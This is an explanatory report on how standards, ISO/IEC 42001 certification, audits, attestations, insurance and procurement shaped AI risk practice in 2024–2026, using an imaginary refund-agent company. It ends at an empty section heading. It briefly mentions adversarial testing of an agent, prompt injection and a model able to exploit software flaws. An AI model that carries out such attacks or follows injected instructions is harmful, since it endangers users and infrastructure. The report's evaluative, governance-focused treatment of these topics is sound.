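# AI Risk Practice Through Standards, Assurance, Insurance and Procurement, 2024–2026

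## Private routes to safety practice and how to judge their reach

AI risk management is the work of finding out how an AI system could cause harm, making that harm less likely, and preparing in case it happens anyway. Governments can require this work by law, and private parties can require it too. Between 2024 and 2026, much of the pressure on companies that build or use AI came from customers, insurers, auditors and the prospect of a lawsuit. Businesses wrote AI terms into their purchasing contracts, large technology companies obtained certificates for how they manage AI, and some insurers began to exclude AI losses from their policies while others sold cover for them.

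Much of this activity concerned ordinary reliability and security problems, meaning false answers, leaked data or wrong actions by an automated assistant. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable general-purpose models. A further worry is that one of these models could contribute to mass harm through weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure or a loss of human control. A mechanism that works well on everyday failures may do nothing to reduce this risk.

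### Buyers, insurers, auditors and courts

Electrical safety in the United States is the usual example of a practice that spread before any law required it. In 1894 property insurers, facing a new kind of fire hazard, founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which wrote safety requirements for electrical equipment and tested products against them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how insurers took the UL mark as a sign that they could cover a risk, retailers and wholesalers looked for it on appliances, and electrical codes and courts later came to rely on UL's requirements. In 1996 UL issued a standard for a device that detects dangerous electrical arcing, and in 1999 the national electrical code required the device. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Trout and colleagues offer this as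 evidence that standards save lives, but a raw count over 23 years cannot separate the device's effect from that of newer wiring or better-built houses. Their lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains its own AI standard and stands to gain from the comparison.

Buyers are often the first to ask suppliers about AI safety. Most organisations buy their AI systems rather than build them, so the purchase is a natural point of control. A supplier that fixes a problem to win one contract can also show evidence of the fix to the next customer. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes procurement teams starting to treat AI governance as a contractual obligation and investors asking for assurance, meaning outside checks that give others grounds to trust a system or organisation. techUK is a trade association whose members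 include sellers of such checks, and it gives no figures for the demand.

In underwriting, an insurer decides whether to cover a risk, on what terms and at what price, so it can refuse a careless applicant or charge it more. The insurer also loses money when it misjudges a risk, whereas an auditor on a fixed fee usually does not. Trout and colleagues see this as the main reason to involve insurers, who would have a financial motive to find out which checks predict losses. That motive extends only to losses the policy covers.

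Auditors inspect and report, and their reports change behaviour when somebody acts on them. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted over 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It also found that the quality of these companies' services was unclear.

The slowest pressure comes through the courts. In a negligence case, the court decides whether the defendant took reasonable care. American courts often use the Hand formula, named after the judge Learned Hand, under which a company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose cost, *B*, is lower than *P × L*, the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If a filter costs $20,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $1 million loss by five percentage points, it prevents an average of $50,000 in losses a year, so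 leaving it out looks negligent. Under US common law, a certificate will almost never settle such a case by itself, according to Trout and colleagues. But a widely used standard can shape what a judge or jury expects of a sensible company, and the paperwork behind a certificate can help the defence.

### The political setting

Anda Bologa of the think tank CEPA argues that companies turned to private standards because clear public rules were missing. In July 2023 seven AI companies gave the White House voluntary promises on safety testing and security. That October President Biden issued an executive order which, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), required developers of powerful systems to run safety tests and share the results with the federal government before deployment. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised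 to publish plans for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and in December 2025 he signed an order aimed at the growing variety of state AI laws. The European Union passed a binding AI Act, then postponed some of its most demanding duties to 2027 and 2028. Britain left AI to its existing regulators.

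The federal government's interest returned in the spring of 2026. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model strikingly good at finding flaws in software. Soon afterwards the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in Wall Street chief executives to warn them about it, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*. On 2 June Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), under which developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release to selected partners. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days. Participation is voluntary, and the law firm Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that a clause rules out mandatory licensing. By October, however, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was describing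 a "de facto" licensing system whose framework the administration had not published. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also held talks about a standards body of their own, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, cites a report that a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had prompted the talks. Hassabis used the self-regulatory body of American stockbrokers as his model. In November Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the public positions of five large developers and found a variety of proposals but no clear rules.

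### One company, several kinds of check

People often confuse "certified" with "accredited" and "audited" with "tested". An imaginary company, Larkfield, can help to show the differences. Larkfield sells an AI agent, a system that plans and takes actions with little human supervision. The agent answers billing questions for retailers and issues refunds. Larkfield did not train the underlying model but pays a frontier developer for access to it. This makes Larkfield a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own product or operations.

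Larkfield begins with a framework, which is broad guidance that a company adapts for its own use. It picks the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and works through the recommendations, but it is accountable to no one for the result. Then a bank considering buying the agent wants something an outsider can check, so Larkfield turns to a standard, a published set of requirements that is stricter and easier to audit than a framework. Trout and colleagues draw this distinction but add that the line is very blurry in practice. Larkfield chooses ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard that sets requirements for how Larkfield runs its processes but not for how well the agent performs.

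The next step is an audit, which ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the official vocabulary of the field, defines as a process of obtaining relevant information and evaluating it objectively against stated requirements. The type of audit depends on who does it. An audit by Larkfield's own staff, or by a consultant working under Larkfield's control, is a first-party audit. An audit by the bank, as a prospective user, would be a second-party audit. A third-party auditor is independent of Larkfield and has no interest in using the agent. If the third party concludes that Larkfield meets the standard and issues a written statement saying so, that statement is a certification. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which co-publishes the standard, does not issue certificates, and ISO's *Conformity assessment* directs companies to outside certification bodies.

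An accreditation body vouches for the certifier by recognising it as competent and impartial. ANSI's *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification* puts accreditation at the top of the process for this reason. Larkfield receives its certificate from a certifier that holds the accreditation.

Another customer asks Larkfield for an attestation. ISO/IEC uses the word for any formal statement that someone has demonstrated conformity with requirements, including a certificate or Larkfield's own declaration. Accountants use it more narrowly, for a signed opinion on whether a company's claim is fairly stated against set criteria. For example, an accountant might examine Larkfield's claim that it logs every refund the agent issues. A customer who asks a software supplier for an attestation report usually means the accountants' kind.

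None of the checks described so far requires anyone to run the agent, but a model evaluation does. Trout and colleagues compare the difference to asking whether a car stops within a certain distance rather than merely whether it has brakes. In an evaluation, testers give the model tasks, or attack it, and record what it does. They might try a thousand times to trick Larkfield's agent into an unjustified refund and report that forty attempts worked. That measurement becomes a pass or a fail only once somebody sets a threshold. Outside evaluators also test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, but they do so at the developer, upstream of Larkfield. Larkfield could hold its certificate and its accountant's opinion even if nobody had tested the underlying model for such abilities.

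### A wrong refund and a dangerous capability

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page of the website ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. The airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website and found that it had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot's accuracy. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, or C$812.02 with interest and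 fees. Trout and colleagues write that courts ordered the airline to honour the invented discount, which is slightly inaccurate because the decision came from a tribunal and awarded damages.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the decision does not discuss testing methods or any AI standard. Companies can learn from the decision that they must take care, but very little about what that care involves. A recognised standard could fill that gap, but the case provides no evidence that one has done so yet.

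The private routes are well suited to this failure. The victim was a customer, who noticed the error and could bring a claim. The company that ran the chatbot could have prevented the error by checking the chatbot's answers against its fare policy. The loss was small, and such errors recur often enough for auditors and insurers to learn from them.

An attacker could use a model with the abilities of Mythos Preview to shut down a regional power grid. Trout and colleagues describe that model as able to discover and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser without human help. The model would not have malfunctioned, and Larkfield's careful checks on refunds would be irrelevant. The victims would be strangers who have no contract with the developer, the damage might exceed what the developer could pay, and insurers would have no set of similar cases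 from which to work out a price. Trout and colleagues concede that insurers will always struggle to control or price criminal misuse.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that market forces may be too weak to secure frontier safety, partly because of unpriced externalities, which are costs that fall on outsiders. It recommends that governments include audits of frontier developers in their purchasing rules, but concludes that even strong purchasing rules are unlikely to deal fully with the risk.

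The word "catastrophe" makes the two cases sound more alike than they are. In insurance, it means a rare loss of roughly hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A fault at one model provider that stopped work at thousands of insured businesses could qualify even if nobody was hurt. Trout and colleagues estimate that private insurers could bear catastrophes into the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain. They consider larger losses from what they call societal-scale risks, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure or a biological attack, almost uninsurable in private markets. The AI policies on sale in 2026 had limits in the tens of millions of dollars. An insurer that talks about modelling AI catastrophes may therefore mean an event a thousandth the size of the one that worries a safety researcher.

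### Four questions to ask of any mechanism

Four questions help establish how far a certificate, contract clause or insurance policy reaches: what the assessor examines, which harms the requirements name, what evidence the assessor sees, and what happens on failure.

An assessment can examine an organisation, a product or a model, and a good result for one does not carry over to the others. OpenAI and Anthropic both hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but as CEPA points out, these do not guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude. A certificate may also cover only part of an organisation's AI operations, as those held by Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft do.

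Requirements need to name specific harms because a general duty to assess risks lets a company choose which risks to list. Larkfield would sensibly list mistaken refunds and leaked card numbers. A frontier developer could meet the same duty with a similar list, unless the requirements specifically mentioned help with weapons or with attacks on infrastructure.

Evidence ranges from a questionnaire the company fills in itself to direct access to the model and internal records. Assurance firms told the UK government that they often lack the information they need because clients worry about confidentiality, put commercial delivery first, or do not realise what risks their systems pose. Even a well-informed assessor may have poor tools. The roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm.

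If a certified organization fails to meet the standard, the certifier can suspend or withdraw its certificate, which under ISO/IEC's definitions was never a legal guarantee. Losing the certificate has little effect unless someone relied on it. A customer that did can end the contract, and an insurer may dispute a claim if the policyholder misrepresented its certification or let it lapse.

The same questions apply to public schemes. Under the June 2026 order, the government examines the model itself, the harm considered is advanced cyber capability, and the evidence comes from up to 30 days of access. Developers can formally decline to take part and still release their models. Conner's phrase "de facto" licensing implies that they may have less freedom in practice. While the framework remains unpublished, outsiders cannot tell what consequences a developer would face after a bad result.

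## What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate establishes

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard that Larkfield chose, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its work with AI. ISO and its partner body for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), published it in December 2023. India later adopted the text unchanged, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces it in full. The standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI products, so the same clauses apply to Larkfield and Anthropic.

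How much a certificate tells a buyer depends largely on choices the company made before the auditor arrived.

### From planning to correction

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. They follow the plan-do-check-act cycle from quality management, in which an organisation plans and prepares its work (clauses 4 to 7), carries it out (clause 8), checks the results (clause 9) and corrects what went wrong (clause 10).

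Under clause 4, Larkfield decides what the management system covers. It considers what its AI systems are for, its role in relation to them and whose expectations it has to meet, and then writes down the boundary. It might include the refund agent and leave out its personnel department's software for sorting job applications. The later clauses apply only inside that boundary. Clause 5 requires senior managers to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility for it, and clause 7 covers resources, competent staff and record-keeping.

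The central step is in Clause 6, which requires Larkfield to set risk criteria, its own rules for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Larkfield then works out what could go wrong, how likely that is and how bad the consequences would be for the company, individuals and society, and compares the result with the criteria. Suppose Larkfield decides to tolerate any fault that costs customers less than $5,000 a month in total. If the agent wrongly refuses about $4,000 of refunds a month, Larkfield can record the risk and accept it with a manager's approval. A competitor with a limit of $500 would have to act on the same fault. Both could pass the audit, because the standard sets no limit of its own. *The ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Requirements Explained* (2024), from the certification firm Schellman, advises applicants to identify their own appetite for risk.

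The same clause requires an AI system impact assessment, which Schellman highlights as going beyond the more familiar ISO standards. Unlike the risk assessment, which starts from the company's objectives, the impact assessment starts from the people the system could affect. It must cover the consequences of deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse for individuals, groups and societies. Larkfield might find that customers who write poor English get fewer refunds than others with the same complaint. It would have to document that finding and consider it in the risk assessment, but it would decide for itself which outsiders may see it.

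Under Clause 8, Larkfield carries out the plans. It repeats its assessments at planned intervals and whenever it proposes a significant change, such as switching to a new underlying model. Clause 9 requires monitoring, internal audits and a regular review by top management. If Larkfield finds a nonconformity, a failure to meet a requirement, Clause 10 requires it to correct the failure, look for the cause and check whether the same thing could happen elsewhere.

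### The controls and the right to leave some out

Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls under nine headings. A control is any measure that keeps a risk in check or changes it. Examples include a channel for staff to report concerns, a record of where training data came from, and event logging that runs at least while the system is in use.

A company does not have to adopt all 38 controls. It first decides which controls its own risks call for, then compares them with Annex A to make sure it has missed nothing necessary. It records the result in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies what the company included and excluded. Larkfield, which trains no models, could leave out the control on preparing data and explain why. A company can justify excluding a control on the grounds that its own risk assessment found it unnecessary. A few controls, including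 those on the AI policy and the impact assessment, repeat duties from the main clauses, so a company cannot avoid those duties by excluding the controls. Still, Google Cloud's customer page *ISO/IEC 42001* accurately states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

Annex B adds guidance on each control, some of it demanding. For example, the reporting channel should allow anonymous reports, have qualified staff with powers to investigate, and protect people from reprisals. Such a channel would help an engineer at a frontier developer who thought a safety test had been rushed. But companies can extend, modify or replace the guidance, and they do not have to explain in the statement of applicability why they ignored any of it. A buyer who sees only the certificate therefore cannot tell which controls the supplier has or how well it carries them out.

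### Two stages, then yearly visits

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors read the documents, including the scope, the risk criteria, the assessments and the statement of applicability, and judge whether the company is ready. In stage 2 they look for evidence that the company does what the documents describe. At Larkfield they might pick several complaints about refunds and follow each one from the event log to the corrective action, interviewing the staff involved. *Volume IX · ISO/IEC 42001:2023 · Edition 2026.1* (2026), a guide on a personal website, notes that audits for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, follow the same sequence but use different evidence. For ISO/IEC 42001, the evidence includes documentation of models, impact assessments and the management of AI components from other companies.

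Auditors classify the gaps they find as major or minor nonconformities, and a major one normally blocks the certificate until the company fixes it. According to Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023*, certificates run for three years, with a surveillance audit each year and a renewal audit at the end. Surveillance audits are narrower than the first audit, but they let the certifier notice if a company has stopped holding its reviews or has changed its products without reassessing them.

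The published audit results are clean. *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* (Gauthier and Leist) reports that IBM completed the certification process in under three months with no nonconformities. *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* (Patil) reports that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, passed that audit in November 2025 without findings. Both companies' long experience of ISO audits may explain these results. But a company also chooses its own scope and risk criteria and applies when it feels ready, and companies rarely publicize audits that went badly.

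### The chain above the auditor

Certifiers must follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets general requirements for bodies that certify any kind of management system. Since July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has added requirements for AI. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (ISO/IEC, 2025) covers the technical competence of auditors and the time an audit should take. It also forbids certifiers to advise their certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or to carry out clients' internal audits, even if they call them inspections or assessments. Certifiers must hold insurance or an equivalent in proportion to their clients' turnover, but this covers failures in meeting ISO/IEC 42001 and excludes product liability. If Larkfield's agent harmed someone, the victim could not claim compensation under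 this cover.

National accreditation bodies check that certifiers follow these rules. They include the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) and the Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA) in the Netherlands. India's NABCB begins with a document review. Its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) is a form in which the certifier lists its own documents against a checklist that includes the ISO/IEC 42006 requirements, and the assessors fill in the rest. Many accreditation bodies belong to the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which allows a certificate issued in one country to be recognised in others. In *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, AWS tells customers that every country with an IAF member recognises certificates from AWS's certifier, the American firm Schellman.

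The best-known certificates appeared before the international rules on AI competence for auditors were final. AWS, Google Cloud and Anthropic announced theirs between November 2024 and January 2025, about six to eight months before those rules were published as ISO/IEC 42006. ANAB had also accredited Schellman in 2024, before the rules were final. Canada's accreditation body used a draft of the standard to accredit its first certifier, and IAF (2025) reported in September 2025 that the certifier was still moving to the published version. The British certifier BSI had accreditation from both UKAS and the Dutch body by late November 2025, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025), although CEPA dates the UKAS decision to January 2026. BSI (2026) announced its accreditation by ANAB in March.

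### Who holds a certificate

AWS was the first major cloud provider to announce a certificate, in November 2024. The certificate covered Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models; Amazon Q Business, a workplace assistant; and two tools that extract text from documents and speech. *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (Manfra, 2024) announced Google Cloud's certificate on 18 December. That certificate now covers Google's cloud platform, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app. On 13 January 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate, issued by Schellman, and described itself as one of the first frontier developers to obtain one.

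Microsoft has at least two certification scopes. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* describes one that consists of Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, the assistants in its office software. A separate Microsoft announcement describes another that covers Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, a cloud service that includes OpenAI's models. IBM's certificate is unusual because it covers a family of language models, Granite, rather than services built on them.

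OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 status is unclear. CEPA names it among the certificate holders, and StackPosture, a website that tracks suppliers' compliance claims, recorded the standard on OpenAI's own pages on 10 June 2026. But the table in OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, matches eight business products to an accountants' security report and two ISO standards for security and privacy, and does not list ISO/IEC 42001. The omission is odd because the two listed ISO standards are also management-system standards. OpenAI may hold a certificate that covers none of those products, or the table may be incomplete. A buyer who needs to know would have to ask for the certificate.

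Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers do not appear on CEPA's list, but the list covers only prominent examples, so a company missing from it may still hold a certificate. There is also no official worldwide total of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. ISO's survey for 2024, which GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) summarises, counted certificates for 16 standards, but not for ISO/IEC 42001. It found 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001.

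### What the scope statements cover

The scope statement defines which activities the auditor examined, and small differences in wording matter. Automation Anywhere, a Californian company that sells software for automating office work, received its certificate in October 2025. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) defines the scope as the management system for AI products delivered to the company's customers, including its "custom homegrown models" and models it obtains through Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The scope also covers the data science team and the staff who design, develop and test these products, so the company's work on its own models appears to be included. The training of the outside models is not included, since other companies do it. The certificate lists "AI User" among the company's roles, but the scope still consists of products for customers, so an AI tool that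 Automation Anywhere bought to screen its own job applicants would probably be outside it.

The certificate also carries a warning that it should "in no way imply" that the company's products, processes or services are certified. Announcements can obscure this. ServiceNow, which sells workplace software, told customers that its certification "validates that ServiceNow AI capabilities meet rigorous standards". A footnote limits the scope to the management system that supports ServiceNow AI, including tools that use its own and other companies' models. The footnote lists ServiceNow as an AI producer and AI provider. The producer role includes development, so work on its own models seems to be covered. No user role is listed, which suggests that the company's internal use of AI was not part of the audit.

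For a frontier developer, the important question is whether the scope covers the teams that train new models and test them for dangerous abilities. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) contains a scope statement, though the announcement mentions processes for designing, developing and deploying AI systems. Anthropic lists the certificate on a help page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API, and directs users of the consumer versions elsewhere. This suggests the certificate centres on what Anthropic sells to businesses, and it may or may not extend to model training. Google's scope is a list of named products that does not include Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models.

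One model can therefore appear within several certificates while its training falls under none. Automation Anywhere's scope includes OpenAI models that it obtains through a Microsoft service, and Microsoft's own scope includes that service. Each certificate concerns how its holder manages the model. A supplier control in Annex A has a company check that what it buys fits its own approach to responsible AI, but this does not give Automation Anywhere's auditor access to OpenAI's training records. AWS similarly tells its customers that its certificate does not automatically certify them.

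### False answers and dangerous abilities under one control

Control A.6.2.4 requires the company to define and document checks that a system meets its specification (verification) and suits its intended use (validation), and to specify criteria for using those checks. The guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition suggests choosing test data that represents real use, setting criteria for release and deciding on "acceptable error rates", but it gives no figure for an acceptable rate.

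Suppose Larkfield tests its agent on 1,000 past billing questions and sets a limit of 2% false answers. The agent gets 31 wrong, or 3.1%. Another control, A.6.2.5, requires Larkfield to make sure that appropriate requirements are met before deployment, so it cannot ignore its own limit. It could improve the agent or restrict it to easier questions. It could also raise the limit to 4%, because the guidance lists performance requirements among the things a company should reconsider when a system falls short. The auditor would look for the test plan, the result and the reasons for the decision. A missing record would be a nonconformity, but the auditor would have little basis for objecting that 4% is too high.

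Even so, the control is useful here because it requires somebody at Larkfield to measure the error rate, write it down and put their name to a decision. If Air Canada had kept such records, it could have shown them to the tribunal. Customers can also compare Larkfield's error rate with a competitor's and write their own limit into the contract.

A frontier developer whose new model is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws would have to measure how much the model could help an attacker and how well its safeguards hold up. An error rate would not help, since the model becomes more dangerous as it makes fewer mistakes. The standard provides a basis for these measurements. The impact assessment has to include foreseeable misuse and consequences for society, and the guidance on A.6.2.4 recommends a plan for evaluating risks to societies. A developer that recognises cyberattacks as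 a foreseeable misuse must assess and document them.

The standard does little to help it recognise them. The guidance on societal impacts discusses energy use, access to loans, election misinformation, biased criminal justice and deaths from malfunctioning vehicles. It lists national security without elaboration, and does not mention weapons, attacks on infrastructure or loss of human control.

Two developers could both run the test and find that their models each break into a simulated company network in three attempts out of ten. One holds its model back because it has decided that any success rules out release. The other releases its model because it has decided to accept up to five successes if it monitors its users. An auditor could pass both on this control, because each has defined a measure, specified a criterion, recorded the result and obtained its managers' approval for the remaining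 risk. Those managers work for the developer, while the people exposed to the risk are mostly strangers who will never see the assessment. If the scope includes only commercial products, the control may not cover a model that the developer keeps for internal use.

### A general standard and its price

ISO/IEC 42001 deliberately sets no thresholds. An error rate that suits a refund agent would be unacceptable in a system that reads medical scans, and a limit written in 2023 would have reflected that year's models. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video software, told CEPA that it is hard for rigid rules to keep up with AI, and that standards had given his company structure for managing risk, data security and privacy. The standard also shares its layout with ISO 9001, for quality, and ISO/IEC 27001. A company that already holds those certificates can add AI to its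 existing meetings, audits and records, and keep the same routine when new models replace old ones.

Voica's remark is one of the few public claims that the standard changed how a company works. The larger developers describe certification as something closer to confirmation of what they were already doing. Anthropic wrote that the certificate "builds on our existing work", including its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's plan for managing severe risks. Gauthier and Leist wrote that it validated years of investment at IBM, and they described the stress-testing of Granite models against real-world threats as going "beyond certification requirements". Preparing for an audit may still have exposed gaps that the companies fixed without saying so, but their announcements describe none.

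IAF, the international association of accreditation bodies, calls ISO/IEC 42001 "intentionally general" in its account of Canada's pilot and recommends that higher-risk uses pair it with schemes containing testable criteria and sampling rules. It compares these to schemes that certifiers already use in forestry and food safety. Part of the aim is to stop auditors from interpreting the same requirement differently. ISO/IEC 42006 permits such a pairing by allowing a product certification scheme to incorporate an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Trout and colleagues also want prescriptive standards for AI agents, and newer certificates such as AIUC-1 and STAR for AI try to supply more specific requirements. A scheme that covered dangerous abilities would have to specify which abilities the developer must test for and what result would prevent a release.

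## Accounting firms, certification bodies and specialist auditors

No matter how specific a standard is, someone has to check that companies meet it, and the company being checked usually hires the checker. Larkfield could hire a certification body, an accounting firm or a specialist in testing AI, and each would provide a different document.

### What each kind of firm sells

Certification bodies audit a company against a published standard and issue a certificate. BSI, Schellman and the Norwegian firm DNV did this in other fields, such as information security, before they did it for AI. DNV's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* reports that the firm has 80,000 customers. DNV also sells training and a "gap analysis", a trial inspection that lets a company fix faults before the official audit.

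Accounting firms sell a signed opinion on a claim a company makes about itself. The four largest, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC (the "Big Four"), also advise companies on how to govern AI.

Specialist firms concentrate on the AI system. Coval, for example, tests AI voice agents, and a few non-profit organisations evaluate frontier models. BABL AI, a specialist auditor, complains that vendors call their systems "fair" or "safe" and that independent parties have no consistent way to judge those claims. Its *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* proposes building on ISAE 3000, the international standard accountants use to examine claims other than financial accounts, but concedes that the standard needs more work before it suits AI.

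These categories overlap. BSI, a certification body, also tests algorithms and datasets. The accounting firm Armanino has a certification arm with ANAB accreditation. PwC Canada (2026) entered the certification business in February and advertised "accreditation services", although accreditation is something a certifier receives from an accreditation body.

The term "assurance" is just as ambiguous. According to Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the audit-software company Caseware calls the product an "evaluation report" because the law in some places restricts who may use the word "assurance". The American and Canadian accountancy bodies, AICPA and CPA Canada, warned in a joint report that technology consultancies and internal audit teams also sell "assurance" without necessarily following accountants' professional standards.

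### How an attestation works

Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* summarises that joint report. An accountant needs a subject to examine, a party responsible for it, and criteria to measure it against. The criteria should be relevant, objective, measurable, complete and understandable. The accountant then gathers enough evidence to support a written conclusion.

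Suppose Larkfield's managers claim that between January and June the company logged every refund its agent issued. Under the criteria, a log entry counts only if it appears within a minute and shows the amount, the customer and the reason. The accountant picks 200 refunds from Larkfield's bank records and looks for each one in the log. The sample comes from the bank records because a sample drawn from the log could not include a refund that nobody logged. If three refunds are missing, the accountant finds out why and decides whether the gap is material, meaning big enough to change the mind of someone relying on the claim.

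The strength of the accountant's conclusion depends on which service Larkfield bought. An examination gives reasonable assurance and a review gives limited assurance, a distinction the Journal of Accountancy sets out for sustainability reports. In an examination, the accountant tests the logging system in depth and concludes that the claim is fairly stated. In a review, the accountant mostly asks questions and looks for anomalies, and reports finding no sign that the claim is wrong. A third option is the agreed-upon-procedures report, which Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* offers for AI. The accountant carries out a fixed list of steps and reports the results without an opinion. Larkfield's customer might read that the agent answered 191 of 200 test questions correctly and would have to decide whether that was good enough.

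Criteria are the weak point of these engagements. AICPA and CPA Canada acknowledge that accountants lack suitable criteria for qualities such as fairness and explainability, and that the company commissioning the work may end up choosing the criteria itself. Supkis Cheek calls this "scope negotiation". Some negotiation is unavoidable because, as EY's Richard Jackson points out, an AI that performs heart surgery needs a very different level of precision from one that books holidays. But negotiation also lets Larkfield choose a claim about logging, which it will pass, over a claim about wrongful refusals, which it might not. Timing is also a problem, because an opinion covering January to June describes a system that Larkfield may have replaced in July.

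Software buyers already know this kind of document from SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant examines a supplier's controls over areas such as security, availability and privacy. The SOC 2 criteria are due for revision, and KPMG expects the new version to cover AI. Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* describes drafts from February and March 2026 that would also change the general American rules for attestation. Comments are due by 30 June.

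An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, by contrast, shows a buyer that Larkfield's management system met a standard that Larkfield did not write. An attestation covers a stated past period and can assess a single claim much more precisely. For example, a frontier developer could claim that it tested every model for skill at cyberattacks before release and held back any that exceeded its limit. An accountant could find a skipped test by comparing test records with release dates. The accountant's opinion would not cover whether the limit was safe unless the criteria included that question and the accountant brought in people able to judge it.

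### Launches and finished work

Certification bodies entered the field first. ANAB opened its accreditation programme in January 2024, according to ANSI, a month after ISO and IEC published the standard. Schellman (2024) announced on 24 September that it was the first certifier to complete the programme. A-LIGN issued its first certificate, to Synthesia, before ANAB had accredited it, and later told customers that their certificates now counted as accredited. An unaccredited certificate may still be sound, but no accreditation body has checked the certifier's work.

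BSI (2025) announced its UKAS accreditation on 17 November 2025, which supports ITWeb's date over CEPA's. ANAB approved BSI in March 2026, making it the first certifier accredited by all three of UKAS, ANAB and the Dutch RvA. DNV also holds RvA accreditation.

The accounting firms followed in 2025. City AM's *Big Four giants eye AI assurance tools* reported that Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing AI assurance services in the hope of new revenue. PwC (2025) launched its American service on 3 June. On 22 July, PwC UK (2025) offered formal independent assurance over AI controls for the first time. KPMG had announced a service by October. That month, the Center for Audit Quality's *Building Trust in AI* (2025) described the field as in its early stages. The Center represents the American audit profession and had little reason to understate the market. Deloitte (2026) expanded its range of services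 in August 2026.

A service launch shows only that a firm is willing to sell the service. PwC's *Building trust in your AI systems* offers an "AI Risk Report" under AICPA standards but names no client that has one, and Deloitte's announcement names none either. Finished reports may well exist unpublished, because accountants often write such reports for a client's customers. Some services are meant only for the client's internal use. Singapore EDB's *Trusted AI Assurance* describes KPMG's local offering as an honest picture for a company's own leadership and "not a certification exercise".

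Named, completed engagements are scarcer. The certifier LRQA worked with Coval to assess Krew, a provider of AI voice agents, combining an audit with technical tests. LRQA's chief executive called the project "a genuine first". KPMG was the client in two others. It announced that Schellman had certified its US firm's AI management system. Then, in August 2026, it obtained an AIUC-1 certificate for an AI agent it had built (KPMG, 2026). The agent underwent more than 900 tests of ordinary reliability and security, covering problems such as false answers and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads. No Big Four firm signed an opinion on another company's AI in any of the three engagements.

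### Five hundred firms, a handful accredited

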